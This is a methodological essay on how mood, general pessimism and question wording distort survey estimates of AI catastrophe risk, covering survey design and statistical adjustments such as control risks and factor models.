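A lasting outlook, like a bad mood, can raise every estimate a person gives. The temperament of the woman in the polling example may help explain why she started at 24 percent when her neighbor would have said 10. But her temperament was the same on Monday and Wednesday, so it cannot by itself explain why she went up to 30. Contamination is a change caused by an event, so the effect of a stable trait is not contamination.

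The size of the differences in the tournament is also evidence against mood as the explanation. In Johnson and Tversky's first experiment, sad stories raised estimates by about 0.55 in log-odds. On the asteroid question, the most and least worried thirds of the tournament differed by 2.6. For mood to explain that gap, its effect would have to be nearly five times as large outside the laboratory as in the experiment, and everyone in the most worried third would have to have been miserable when they made their forecasts. Participants' forecasts also stayed much the same over several months, while most moods pass in days. This stability is weaker evidence against mood for someone whose depression lasts half a year.

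Researchers can easily mistake a person's general outlook for the effect of a mood. Gloomy people have more bad days than cheerful people. If a survey asks people only once about their mood and about AI, those in bad moods will tend to give higher risk estimates, even if mood never changed anyone's answer. This is another reason for caution about the finding that students who felt worse after the film clips saw more threat from Bush or bin Laden. To find an effect of mood, researchers have to compare each person's answers on bad and better days, or induce moods in people at random.

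A poll's average risk rating can also rise after a disaster without anyone's mood or opinion changing, if pessimists are then more willing than other people to talk to an interviewer.

Outlook may also affect how much a person learns from an event. If a government botches the rescue after an earthquake, someone who already thinks institutions are weak may see this as confirmation and leave her estimate of AI risk unchanged. Someone who had trusted institutions may raise hers considerably. The more optimistic person would then show the larger change, and a large change would be more reasonable for her because she learned more from the event.

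## How to ask for AI risk estimates so that mood does not enter them

Survey designers cannot control respondents' moods or temperaments, but they choose the wording, question order and interview dates. This section covers wording first because it can change an estimate of AI risk far more than mood has in any experiment.

### Two percent or one in 30 million

Karger explains in the interview with Rodriguez and Harris that the researchers who ran the 2022 forecasting tournament also put some of its questions to several hundred members of the public. When the researchers asked for a percentage, the median answer was a 2 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They then showed the same people eight or ten unlikely events with their true probabilities and asked for the odds that AI would cause extinction. This time the median was 1 in 30 million.

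The second answer is 600,000 times smaller than the first, a difference of 13.3 in log-odds. The sad stories in Johnson and Tversky's first experiment raised estimates by about 0.55 in log-odds, so changing the format had roughly 24 times as large an effect.

In a follow-up, the researchers left the smallest probabilities off the list, and several people chose the smallest one left. They may have meant only that extinction was very unlikely. Karger also mentions Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who said on a podcast that she had to be an optimist about AI and then put the chance of extinction at about 15 percent.

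Nobody had tried the experiment on experts or superforecasters when Karger gave the interview in 2024. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, think AI researchers' estimates would be less likely to collapse, because those who had thought more about AI risk gave higher numbers. But wording affected the researchers' answers too. They surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues and randomly gave participants one of three questions about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity.

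| What the question asked for | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| The chance that future AI advances cause it | 5% | 16.2% |
| The chance that they cause it within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| The chance that human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 10% | 19.4% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so the last question should have had the lowest median answer, or at most the same median as the first. Instead, its median was twice as high as the first's. The gap is 0.75 in log-odds, more than double the woman's move from 24 to 30 percent in the polling example. Perhaps mentioning control helped people picture how things could go wrong.

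Forecast dates also changed with the wording of the question. The researchers gave a 50 percent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but at every occupation only by 2116. The 50 percent point for the first milestone was 34 years away when the team asked for the chance by certain years, and 17 years away when it asked for the year at which the chance would reach certain levels.

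Researchers can still measure change if they keep the wording fixed. Grace and colleagues had asked two of the three extinction questions in 2022, and the medians were the same 5 and 10 percent. Comparisons between risks also vary less with the question format than the numbers themselves do. Members of the public gave a 5 percent chance of extinction from any cause when asked for percentages and 1 in 15 million when asked for odds, but AI accounted for 40 percent of the total in one format and 50 percent in the other.

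A fixed format can still hide a mood effect. Someone who picks the smallest number on the list on Monday will probably pick it again on Wednesday, even after a bad Tuesday. Someone who thinks in round percentages may stay at 5% or jump to 10%, a larger jump than the woman's.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend letting forecasters practice with probabilities below 1 percent before they estimate the risk of extinction. Karger's colleagues have also begun testing formats on questions with known answers, such as how many people die from lightning. Early results from a few hundred people suggest that some formats produce more accurate answers than others.

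Even with a perfect format, a forecaster would have to decide which past events resemble an AI catastrophe. Freitas Groff (2023) found that different ways of choosing and combining such comparisons gave starting estimates of AI-caused extinction by 2070 ranging from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* contrasts this with car accidents, where using different past data might change an insurer's estimate by 20 percent. This is a good argument against treating an estimate of 24 percent as a measurement, but a weaker one against asking whether it rose to 30 for a bad reason, such as the forecaster's mood.

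Public statements by AI researchers are even harder to compare, because nobody has asked them all the same question. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, collects three from autumn 2026. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 percent. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50 percent, with no time frame in the statement Klainerman cites. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 percent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Ranking the three by pessimism would be a mistake, because one person could consistently hold more than one of these views.

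### One country, two polls

Americans looked evenly divided about AI in one 2025 poll and worried in another. When Ipsos asked whether products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, 42 percent saw more benefits and 41 percent saw more drawbacks. When Pew asked about feelings, 50 percent were more concerned than excited and 10 percent were more excited than concerned.

Second Raven's *What Do People Really Think About AI?* reports an October 2025 survey of 500 American adults, who answered the Ipsos question about whether AI's benefits are greater than its drawbacks. An AI interviewer also asked what they had been thinking about when they answered. Among the people who had thought only about effects on individuals, such as help with finding information, 62 percent said the benefits were greater and 10 percent disagreed. Among the 36 percent who had also considered society,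 31 percent said the benefits were greater and 39 percent disagreed.

News can therefore change a poll by changing what "AI" brings to mind. If a week of stories about layoffs raised the share of respondents who think about society from 36 to 50 percent, agreement would fall from about 51 to about 46 percent, even if everyone's mood and opinions stayed the same. The evidence for this explanation is limited because people described their thinking only after answering and may have been justifying their answers. The researchers also did not rerun the Pew question.

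Mood is more likely to affect answers to the Pew wording than answers to a question about benefits and drawbacks. Someone in a bad mood who has to say whether she feels concerned or excited about AI could easily report her mood instead. A question about benefits and drawbacks at least directs her attention to AI itself, although the affect heuristic suggests that her feelings would influence that answer too.

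### An hour of argument at Harvard

In March 2026, Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and coauthor of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard about the danger the book describes. He talked for about 13 minutes, discussed objections with the physicist Greg Kestin for 35, and took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that 89 of the roughly 180 people present answered the same questions before and after the event. Their mean estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment if AI companies go largely unimpeded rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent.

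The rise is about 0.26 in log-odds, nearly as large as the woman's. The event was about AI and gave people arguments they could weigh, so the rise is persuasion rather than contamination. People who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates by 12 points on average, and those who had heard a great deal raised theirs by 3. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered theirs.

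That pattern is what one would expect if the arguments changed people's estimates, since they would mainly affect people who hadn't already heard them. But fear could also explain it, because an hour on human extinction is frightening and fear may have the most influence on people without a settled view. Some may also have reported higher numbers because they felt that the occasion called for it. If Kestin and Soares had also asked about an asteroid strike before and after, they could have seen whether the audience left more worried about AI in particular or about everything.

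The audience's initial estimate was three times the 16.2 percent mean that AI researchers gave to nearly the same question. People who attend a lecture with that title are not typical, and the assumption that companies go unimpeded probably also raised the estimates.

The poll also offered seven ranges instead of a blank for a number. The woman's answers of 24 and 30 percent would both have fallen in the range from 20 to 40, so the poll would not have recorded her change. Someone who went from 39 to 41 would have counted as moving 20 points, because Kestin and Soares calculated the mean from the middle of each range. Everyone below 5 percent shared one answer, so ranges like these can't show differences among skeptics.

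### What the expert surveys ask

Surveys of AI experts have become larger and more careful, but none described here appears to measure mood or ask the same experts about a danger unrelated to AI.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes the most elaborate of these methods. The researchers questioned 272 experts in three rounds from September to November 2025. For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, and could explain their answers in writing. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses within five years. Between rounds, experts saw one another's ratings and reasons.

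Experts gave each of the study's 24 AI risks at least a 5 percent chance of catastrophic harm, even assuming that governments and companies made sensible efforts to reduce the danger. Every AI risk may be that serious, or people dividing 100 points among five levels of harm may rarely leave the worst level nearly empty. Asking about a non-AI risk, such as volcanoes, with the same five levels would have helped to tell which. Experts also rated only the risks in their own fields, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one, and a difference between two risks may partly be a difference between the groups that rated them.

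*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) came closer to an experiment on the effect of feeling. The 111 participants rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", before and after reading a randomly assigned passage. One passage was a vivid scenario about the near future, and another was an ordinary news article about AI that did not mention catastrophe. The methods include no question about how frightened each passage made people, which could have shown whether fear accounted for any change.

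*Do as I Say, Not as You Do* by Loakman and Lin (2026) compares 76 people who research or build AI with 212 members of the public. Both groups rated statements about topics such as copyright, consciousness and AI's effect on society. The paper dates the answers only to 2025, so readers can't use it to look for the effect of a particular event. The journal version of the Grace survey, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, gives a more precise date of October 2023.

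The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is best suited to studying mood because it surveys AI scientists, economists, superforecasters and others every month. The eighth survey ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

The panel's questions have had wording problems too. In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Bouchard (2025) objected that experts had to choose among three scenarios for 2030 and that even the slowest described a lot of progress. The question also asked what share of the panel would eventually pick each scenario, and the institute at first reported the answers as probabilities. A forecaster who is 51 percent sure that 30 percent of the panel will pick a scenario gives the same answer as one who is 99 percent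 sure. The institute corrected its description. Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the report, replied that the panel includes tests of how framing affects the answers.

### Eight ways to reduce or detect the effect of mood

Nobody appears to have tested whether any of the following choices keeps mood out of estimates of AI risk. Researchers have tried some of them on estimates of other risks, and the rest come from research on other kinds of judgment.

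| Design choice | Closest evidence | Tried on risk estimates? |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral task first | Ratings of life satisfaction | No |
| Random question order | Ratings of life satisfaction | Not separately |
| Mood item | Ratings of threats and technologies | Yes, with unclear results |
| Prompt naming the mood's source | Ratings of life satisfaction | No |
| Fieldwork over weeks, with dated answers | Political surveys around events | No |
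| Control risks | Estimates of deaths, forecasts of extinction | Yes |
| Conditional steps | Forecasts about AI | Yes, but not against mood |
| Written reasons | Forecasts about AI | Yes, but not against mood |

A survey can cause a bad mood, for instance by asking about a war just before it asks about AI. Putting a neutral task in between, such as describing one's route to work, should give the feeling time to fade. The evidence is the Gallup finding that one question about the respondent's own life removed the effect of questions about politics. But a short task may do little about a mood that people bring with them, and Johnson and Tversky's stories affected estimates even in a questionnaire that seemed unrelated. The task also takes up interview time and could backfire. If Schwarz and Clore are right that a feeling affects judgment more once people forget its cause, a pause might increase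 the effect by helping them forget.

Alternatively, the firm can ask half the respondents, chosen at random, the AI question before the war question and the other half after it, then compare the halves to measure the effect of order. Grace and colleagues suspect that order contributed to the gap between the 2047 and 2116 forecasts, because the people who forecast the automation of all occupations had first considered particular ones, such as surgeons. Randomizing does not remove the effect from anyone's answer, and small samples will miss it. With 1,000 respondents whose answers have a standard deviation of 2 in log-odds, the halves' average answers would have to differ by about 0.25 for the firm to distinguish the difference from chance.

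Asking people about their mood can affect the results whether the question comes before or after the risk question. If it comes before, it may prompt people to discount their mood, which would weaken the effect under study, as may have happened in Mandel and Vartanian's experiment with film clips. If it comes after, thinking about catastrophe may already have made people feel worse, so a high estimate could cause the bad mood instead of the reverse. The best compromise is to ask a random half of the sample before and the other half after. Researchers should ask about fear and anger separately, and also how the day compares with a usual one, because otherwise they can't tell a person who always feels low from someone having a bad day.

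A prompt that names the source of the mood would be a stronger measure. The interviewer might say, "Many people are upset about Tuesday's earthquake. Please set that aside." In the weather study, a casual question about the weather was enough to keep mood out of the answers, but people who have little else to base an estimate of AI risk on might overcorrect and answer too low. The prompt would also remind some people of an earthquake they hadn't been thinking about, and reveal what the researchers were looking for. A firm should therefore give it only to a random part of the sample and treat the result as an experiment.

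A passing mood affects a survey's average less when fieldwork lasts longer. The two-day mood that shifted a ten-day poll by 0.06 in log-odds would shift the expert panel's 22-day survey by only about 0.03, if equal numbers answered each day. Recording the date of each answer takes almost no effort and lets researchers compare answers from before and after a surprise. However, longer fieldwork also leaves more time for real news about AI to emerge. If a company releases an alarming model during the survey, the average will mix estimates made with and without that knowledge.

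### Choosing the control risk

Control risks (dangers unrelated to AI that the same people also rate) have the best evidence of the eight methods. Readers of Johnson and Tversky's leukemia story rated tornadoes as a control, and Clancy used asteroids as one to compare forecasters.

The asteroid is an imperfect control because its probability is so small that many people will give the lowest answer the form allows, which cannot fall and may not rise visibly. The firm should add a danger that people consider about as likely as the AI risk, such as a severe drought in a particular country within ten years, and ask about both in the same format as AI.

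The control must also be unrelated to the event. An earthquake gives people a reason to reconsider the risk of earthquakes, and an election may change their expectations about war, so a firm that cannot predict the news during its survey needs two or three controls. Each control takes time and makes people think about another disaster before the next question, which is one more reason to randomize the order. Researchers can also use the controls to try to adjust the AI estimates afterward.

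### Asking for the steps

A researcher can ask for the chance of each step toward a catastrophe instead of the chance of the catastrophe itself. METR (2025), an organization that evaluates AI models, tried this in a pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute. Eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would become more than three times as fast if AI matched top human researchers on various research tasks by 2027.

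A question like that is less frightening than one about extinction, so a bad mood might influence the answer less. But if mood influences every step, splitting the question increases the total effect. Suppose the woman gives an 80 percent chance that AI surpasses people, a 60 percent chance that people then lose control of it, and a 50 percent chance that this ends in catastrophe. The product is 24 percent. If a bad mood raises each answer by 0.3 in log-odds, the product becomes 32 percent, while the same shift on the single question would give 30 percent. If it raises only the last answer, the product is 28 percent. Nobody has measured which steps mood affects.

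Splitting the question into steps may also make the final estimate too low, because a chain of steps leaves out other routes to the same outcome, such as a dictator using AI without ever losing control of it. Researchers can ask for an overall estimate as well and compare the two, but people then have to reconcile two sets of numbers.

The stronger reason for asking conditional questions is that they show which changes in an estimate an event can justify. On Monday the woman thought the chance of catastrophe was 18 percent with AI regulation and about 28 percent without it. If the election affects AI risk only by making regulation less likely, those two figures should not change by Wednesday, and only her estimate of the chance of regulation should. If both figures have gone up, the election's effect on regulation cannot explain the increase. Saeri and colleagues collected estimates that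 would allow this kind of comparison. Experts gave dangerous AI capabilities a 21.5 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm if organizations and governments carried on as they were, and 12 percent if they made practical efforts to reduce the risk. But both scenarios were described briefly, so an expert could imagine different efforts in September and in November and change her estimate for that reason alone.

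### Asking for the reasons

Asking people to write down their reasons may make them rely more on beliefs than on feelings. The closest evidence is an experiment by Finucane and colleagues, in which students' ratings of risk and benefit were more strongly linked when they had only about five seconds for each. However, the experiment tested time pressure rather than writing. Karger says that nobody knows whether people give better estimates of tiny probabilities when they answer quickly or after long thought.

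People who explain their estimates won't mention a bad mood, since few of Johnson and Tversky's readers thought the stories had influenced them. They may also find gloomy reasons because they feel gloomy. Reasons are more useful when researchers collect them on two dates. If a respondent raises her estimate between Monday and Wednesday, cites the election result and explains what it means for AI companies, a reader can judge whether that supports the higher number. If she raises it by six points but repeats Monday's reasons word for word, something else probably changed her estimate.

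Collecting and reading respondents' reasons takes a lot of work, and busy respondents may give up. A telephone poll can ask for a sentence at most, although the AI interviewer in the Second Raven study suggests an easier way to ask 500 people what they had in mind. Organizers of monthly panels must also decide whether to show respondents their earlier answers. Saeri and colleagues filled in each expert's earlier answers at the start of the next round, which saves effort and helps keep a bad day from changing a considered estimate. It also preserves any effect of mood on the original answer, and would hide any new effect from researchers trying to measure it.

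Karger and colleagues propose a different method, in which separate teams of forecasters predict each other's median estimate and are scored on their accuracy. A forecaster in a low mood would then score worse if she let it affect her prediction, unless the other team was in a similar mood, as it might well be after a national disaster.

A polling firm with ten minutes per interview can't do all of this. Randomizing the order and dating the answers take almost no time, and asking about two control risks would take perhaps a minute. A mood question is the next priority. The neutral task and the prompt can wait until someone has tested them on risk estimates, because either one might make the answers worse.

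## How to separate general pessimism from reasoning about AI in the answers

After a polling firm asks the same people about AI and a few unrelated dangers, it has to work out how much of each AI estimate comes from a tendency to give high numbers for everything. Several statistical methods can help, and all start from the same simple model of an answer.

### A model of one answer

Write y_ij for the log-odds of the probability that person i gives for danger j. The model treats this number as a sum:

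y_ij = m_j + b_j g_i + s_ij + e_ij

The average answer for danger j is m_j, which is higher for a drought than for an asteroid strike. Person i's general pessimism is g_i, which is zero for the average person and positive for a gloomier one. The number b_j is how strongly answers about danger j vary with that pessimism. The domain-specific part, s_ij, comes from person i's beliefs about danger j in particular, such as a belief that AI companies are careless. The rest, e_ij, is noise, for example from misreading a question or picking a round number.

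Suppose the average respondent puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5 percent. The woman in the polling example said 24 percent on Monday, which is 1.79 higher in log-odds. Pessimism might account for 0.6 of that, her beliefs about AI for 1.0, and noise for the remaining 0.19. Many other splits would produce the same answer, so the firm needs more answers to choose between them.

A respondent's answers about unrelated dangers, the control risks, give information about her general pessimism, g. But g has no natural unit, because doubling everyone's g and halving every b, the strength of its effect on an estimate, would leave all the answers unchanged. Researchers can fix the unit by setting b to 1 for the control risks. From here on, b means the value for AI. If b is 1.5, pessimism that raises her estimates of the control risks by 0.2 in log-odds raises her AI estimate by 0.3.

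Log-odds suit this model because they have no upper or lower limit. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) use a similar unlimited scale for forecasts in *Bias, Information, Noise*. They point out that a large bias leaves less room for noise on the probability scale, which runs only from 0 to 1, so researchers can't properly separate the two.

A single AI question cannot separate s from e. If the woman's estimate is higher than her pessimism explains, she may have good reasons or may have answered carelessly. The firm can find out how common each is by asking two differently worded AI questions, or by asking the same one again later, because beliefs should affect both answers while noise should differ between them.

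For example, suppose AI estimates have a variance of 4 in log-odds, and answers to two AI questions have a covariance of 2.8. If the firm estimates from the control risks that pessimism accounts for 1.0 of the covariance, beliefs about AI account for the other 1.8, and the remaining 1.2 of the variance is noise. With only one AI question, the firm could tell only that beliefs and noise together account for 3.0 of the variance. Using two questions overstates the role of beliefs if people remember their first answer and repeat it, because the noise in the first answer then carries over to the second.

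### Subtracting the control risks

The simplest adjustment is to subtract the change in the control risks from the change in the AI estimate. Epidemiologists use a similar comparison called a negative control. *A Selective Review of Negative Control Methods in Epidemiology* (Shi, Miao and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2020) describes a study of influenza vaccination in elderly people. Vaccinated people had an 18 percent lower risk of going to the hospital with influenza after the flu season, but also a 17 percent lower risk of going with an injury. A flu shot doesn't prevent injuries, so the researchers concluded that vaccinated people probably differed from the others in some way the study had not fully accounted for.

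In an invented example, the average respondent gives a 5 percent chance of an AI catastrophe and a 1.0 percent chance of each control risk before an unrelated event. Afterward the figures are 8 percent and 1.4 percent. The AI estimate rose by 0.50 in log-odds and the control risks by 0.34. Subtracting leaves a rise of 0.16 specific to AI, which alone would have taken the estimate from 5 to 5.8 percent.

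This calculation assumes that b is 1. The table gives the result for other values.

| Value of b | Rise in AI estimate due to pessimism | Rise specific to AI | AI estimate without the added pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 6.8% |
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 5.8% |
| 1.5 | 0.51 | −0.01 | 5.0% |

So the same answers could mean that most of the rise was about AI or that none of it was. Shi and colleagues call the assumption of equal effects rather strong, because the two outcomes are often on different scales. The assumption is doubtful here too, because if mood has more influence on answers to questions that people know little about, b could be above 1 when the control is a familiar danger such as drought.

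The firm has to estimate b from data other than this rise in the AI estimate. If it assumes that the event gave no evidence about AI and that there was no other AI news that week, then the whole rise was contamination and b is about 0.50/0.34, or 1.5. It can't then use this value to show that nothing specific to AI happened, because it has already assumed that.

Subtraction is also much less useful for one person than for an average, because noise that mostly cancels out across a thousand respondents doesn't cancel for the woman. If the noise in each answer has a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds, the difference between her change on AI and her change on one control risk has a standard deviation of 2 from noise alone. Her rise of 0.3 is far too small to interpret by subtraction.

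### Estimating b

The firm can estimate b by regression on the answers people gave before the event. It plots each person's AI estimate against their average estimate for the control risks and fits a line, whose slope is an estimate of b. The distance of a person's AI estimate above or below the line shows how unusual that estimate is for someone with their level of general pessimism.

The slope will usually be too low, though, because some people's control answers are high for reasons other than pessimism, such as a careless guess or a special interest in asteroids. The share of variation in the control answers that comes from pessimism is called their reliability. If beliefs about the control risks have nothing to do with AI, the slope will on average equal b times this reliability. With a reliability of 0.4, a true b of 1.5 would produce a slope of 0.6. In the example, the firm would then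 report an adjusted estimate of 6.6 percent instead of the correct 5.0 percent.

Using changes in people's answers makes this worse, because each change includes the noise from two answers. If the event's effect on pessimism varies between people with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the noise in each answer has a standard deviation of 1, the reliability of the changes is 0.25/2.25, or about 0.11. If the true b were 1, the firm would estimate it at about 0.11 and subtract only about 11% of what it should.

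Shi and colleagues describe a way around this, which uses another variable that is connected to the two outcomes only through their hidden common cause. For AI risk, the variable could be a sad story like Johnson and Tversky's, which the firm gives to a random half of a separate sample. If the story says nothing relevant to any of the dangers, it should affect the answers only through mood, so

b = (story's effect on the AI estimate) / (story's effect on the control risks).

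If the story raises the AI estimate by 0.24 and the control risks by 0.30, b is 0.8. With that value of b, the rise specific to AI in the example is 0.23 and the adjusted estimate is 6.2 percent.

This requires a very large sample. Suppose the story raises both answers by 0.3, each answer has a standard deviation of 2, and the AI and control answers correlate at 0.5. With 1,000 readers and 1,000 non-readers, the 95 percent interval for b would run from about 0.4 to 1.6, which covers every row of the table. With 10,000 people in each group, it would run from about 0.8 to 1.2. If the story barely affects the control risks, the ratio is useless. A story that makes people sad may also give the wrong b for an event that makes them afraid or angry.

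### A factor model

A firm that asks about at least three dangers can estimate b without a story. It has to assume that people's answers about different dangers are related only through g. Then the covariance between two dangers is the product of their two b values and the variance of g. Take AI, an asteroid strike and a drought:

cov(AI, drought) / cov(asteroid, drought) = b_AI / b_asteroid

The drought's own b and the variance of g cancel out. Noise makes the regression slope too low, but not this estimate, because the noise in one answer is unrelated to the noise in another and so doesn't bias these covariances.

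Three dangers give three covariances, just enough to calculate the three unknowns (two b values and the variance of g), so the firm can't check its assumption that a single factor explains the covariances. Four dangers give six covariances for four unknowns, so the firm can test this. If answers about AI and engineered pathogens are more closely related than the other pairs would predict, the firm can add a second factor for dangers from new technology. It then has to judge whether that factor is another kind of pessimism or a shared belief about how fast science is moving.

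The same difficulty applies to g, which includes anything that raises a person's answers about all the dangers. Some people give high numbers for everything, as angry participants may have done in the replication of Lerner and Keltner's work. Asking about good outcomes too, such as a cure for a common disease, helps distinguish this habit from pessimism. Pessimism should lower those answers and raise the answers about dangers, while the habit should raise both.

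### Separating temperament from mood

All these methods except the sad story have another weakness for measuring contamination. On an ordinary Monday, differences in g probably come mostly from temperament, so a regression or factor model based on Monday's answers mainly measures how temperament affects AI estimates. The firm needs to know how mood affects them, and b may be different for mood.

Researchers can split g into a lasting trait and a passing state by surveying the same people repeatedly. Tinhof and Mayer (2025), in *Making Multimethod Latent State–Trait Models for Random and Fixed Situations Accessible*, explain models that divide repeated answers into a part that is stable over time, a deviation specific to each occasion, and measurement error. To tell the deviation from the error, researchers need to ask several questions on each occasion.

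In one example, 425 people rated their own tendency toward negative emotions twice, about 11 days apart. Three of the six items described negative emotions, such as worrying a lot, and three described the opposite, such as being relaxed. Using both kinds lets researchers account for how people respond to positive and negative wording. Including good outcomes in a survey of risks would serve much the same purpose. The most complex of the models used for this generally needs 300 to 500 people.

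The part specific to one occasion may reflect something other than mood. Tinhof and Mayer note that if researchers don't record the situation people were in, this part mixes the effect of the situation with people's different reactions to it, and possibly with the passage of time. A firm should therefore also ask about mood directly and check that people whose estimates rose together on Wednesday also felt worse than usual.

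Panels could also show whether general gloom tends to come before fear of AI or after it. *The Longitudinal Association Between Self‐esteem and Depressive Symptoms in Adolescents* describes a suitable model that separates each person's stable level on two measures from fluctuations around it. Researchers can then test whether a rise above a person's usual level on one measure predicts a later rise on the other. *Problematic smartphone use and academic procrastination over an academic year* reports that this model can be unstable in small samples with fewer than four rounds, and that critics have questioned whether the stable part is always real. The monthly expert panel on AI has enough rounds, but the experts would also have to rate several unrelated dangers each time.

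### How the adjustment goes wrong

Adjusting for a poorly chosen control risk can remove the effect of the reasoning that researchers want to keep. Suppose an AI company releases an alarming model, and people sensibly raise their estimates of both an AI catastrophe and an engineered pandemic. If the figures match the example and the firm uses the pandemic as its control, it will report 5.8 percent instead of 8 percent, although the whole rise came from reasoning about AI.

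Beliefs about AI can also lower someone's estimate of a control risk. The tournament experts' median estimate of the chance of a huge engineered pandemic by 2100 was 10.25 percent. Clancy calculated that it would be 14.62 percent excluding futures in which AI transformed the world or a different kind of disaster ended it. The gap is 0.40 in log-odds, which is more than the rise in the control risks in the example. Someone who becomes more worried about AI may therefore lower her other long-range estimates, and subtracting that fall would exaggerate how much her view of AI had changed. A control with a nearer deadline, such as a drought within ten years, largely avoids this problem.

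Unreliable control questions can produce false links even in very large surveys. In *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, Westfall and Yarkoni (2016) simulate data on ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, which both rise in hot weather. The correlation between the two was 0.49, and it vanished when they controlled for the recorded temperature. When they controlled instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.4, the correlation was still 0.33. They repeated the simulation 10,000 times and found a false link 92 percent of the time.

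A pollster could make the same mistake by concluding that people who follow AI news give higher estimates of AI risk "even after controlling for pessimism". This is more likely with larger samples, because they make it easier to detect whatever pessimism the control questions missed. In one of Westfall and Yarkoni's calculations, with 3,000 people and a reliability of 0.4, researchers would wrongly find a separate effect 48 percent of the time. A reliability of 0.8 reduces that to 16 percent, still well above the usual 5 percent.

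Asking more control questions makes the measure of general pessimism more reliable. If each question has a reliability of 0.4, the average of three has a reliability of 0.67, and the average of six reaches 0.8. A firm that can ask only two or three should use a factor model or another method that allows for unreliability, rather than treat the average as an exact measure of pessimism.

Adjustment can also remove pessimism that people have good reasons for. Suppose one person reasonably gives each of several catastrophes an 8.2 percent chance and another reasonably gives each 2.8 percent, because they disagree about whether governments will cooperate. If the firm uses those catastrophes as controls and sets b to 1, it will conclude that the two people have the same view of AI. But their disagreement about governments is also a disagreement about AI risk, because governments would have to deal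 with AI. It would help to ask both people how likely governments are to cooperate, and to compare people who agree on that.

The event itself can give people a reason to be more pessimistic about several risks, as a botched rescue after an earthquake might. Satopää and colleagues note that when forecasters give similar predictions for one event, they may share information or misconceptions. One person's predictions for several events may be similar for either reason too, and the statistics look the same in both cases.

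Rounding also causes errors when probabilities are small, because many people answer in whole percentages. If a respondent's estimate of a control risk rises from 1.0 to 1.4 percent, she may answer 1 both times, and the firm will see no rise in pessimism. If she answers 2 the second time, the firm will see a rise of 0.70 in log-odds, about twice the real one. Subtracting 0.70 from the rise in the example would give an adjusted AI estimate of 4.1 percent, lower than before the event.

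Answers of zero are a problem because the log-odds of zero are infinitely negative. Satopää and colleagues replaced forecasts of 0 with 0.0001, or 0.01 percent. Under that rule, someone who goes from 0 to 1 percent has risen by 4.6 in log-odds. Replacing zeros with 0.1 percent instead would make the rise 2.3. If a tenth of respondents made that move, the average would rise by 0.46 under the first rule and 0.23 under the second, and either rise could obscure much of the effect of a real mood. Researchers should try several replacement values and report whether the result changes. Letting people answer in odds, such as 1 in 5,000, is better still.

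### Checking whether the pessimism is an error

These adjustments don't show that pessimistic people are wrong. The model sets g to zero for the average person, but the average person may be too cheerful. If so, adjusting everyone toward the average makes the pessimists' estimates less accurate. The only direct check is to ask the same people about events whose outcomes will soon be known and score their answers.

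Satopää and colleagues developed a way to do this that divides forecasting error into bias, lack of information and noise. In their example, someone tosses a fair coin twice and forecasters estimate the chance of two heads. A forecaster with no other information should say 25 percent. One who learns the result of the first toss should say 0 or 50 percent, and this variation reflects information. One who wrongly thinks the coin lands heads 60 percent of the time will say 36 percent, which is bias. One who unknowingly uses the result of an unrelated toss will also say 0 or 50 percent, but this variation is noise because it has nothing to do with the outcome.

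In these terms, moods that vary from person to person are noise. Bias includes both a lasting tendency to overestimate dangers and a bad mood that most respondents share on the day of a survey. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2023) found in *Decomposing the effects of crowd-wisdom aggregators* that simple averaging improves forecasts almost entirely by reducing noise. Averaging therefore does little to correct for a shared bad mood.

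The 2021 paper used data from a forecasting tournament sponsored by the US intelligence community from 2011 to 2015. Thirty days before the outcomes were known, untrained people working alone overestimated how often things would change, while superforecasters had almost no bias and much less noise. Across the comparison groups, removing the noise would have cut the error score by about half, and removing the bias would have cut it by about a quarter. If the same is true of risk estimates, a firm might gain more from asking several questions about AI than from adjusting for pessimism.

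The bias in that study is not pessimism, however, because the researchers coded every question so that "yes" meant a change from the status quo, whether good or bad. One question was whether Serbia would become a candidate for EU membership by the end of 2011. To test for pessimism, researchers would have to code questions by whether the outcome was good or bad, and include plenty of both.

| Kind of respondent | Estimates for bad outcomes | Estimates for good outcomes |
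|---|---|---|
| Too pessimistic | Too high | Too low |
| Expects too much change, or gives high numbers for everything | Too high | Too high |
| Gives high estimates for good reasons | About right | About right |

An overall accuracy score does not show whether someone is too pessimistic, because people can make equally large errors in different directions. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) found that language models could improve their overall scores by similar amounts through different mixtures of bias, information and noise. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the tournament participants' short-range accuracy was unrelated to their estimates of long-run risk, but this does not rule out that the most worried participants were too pessimistic.

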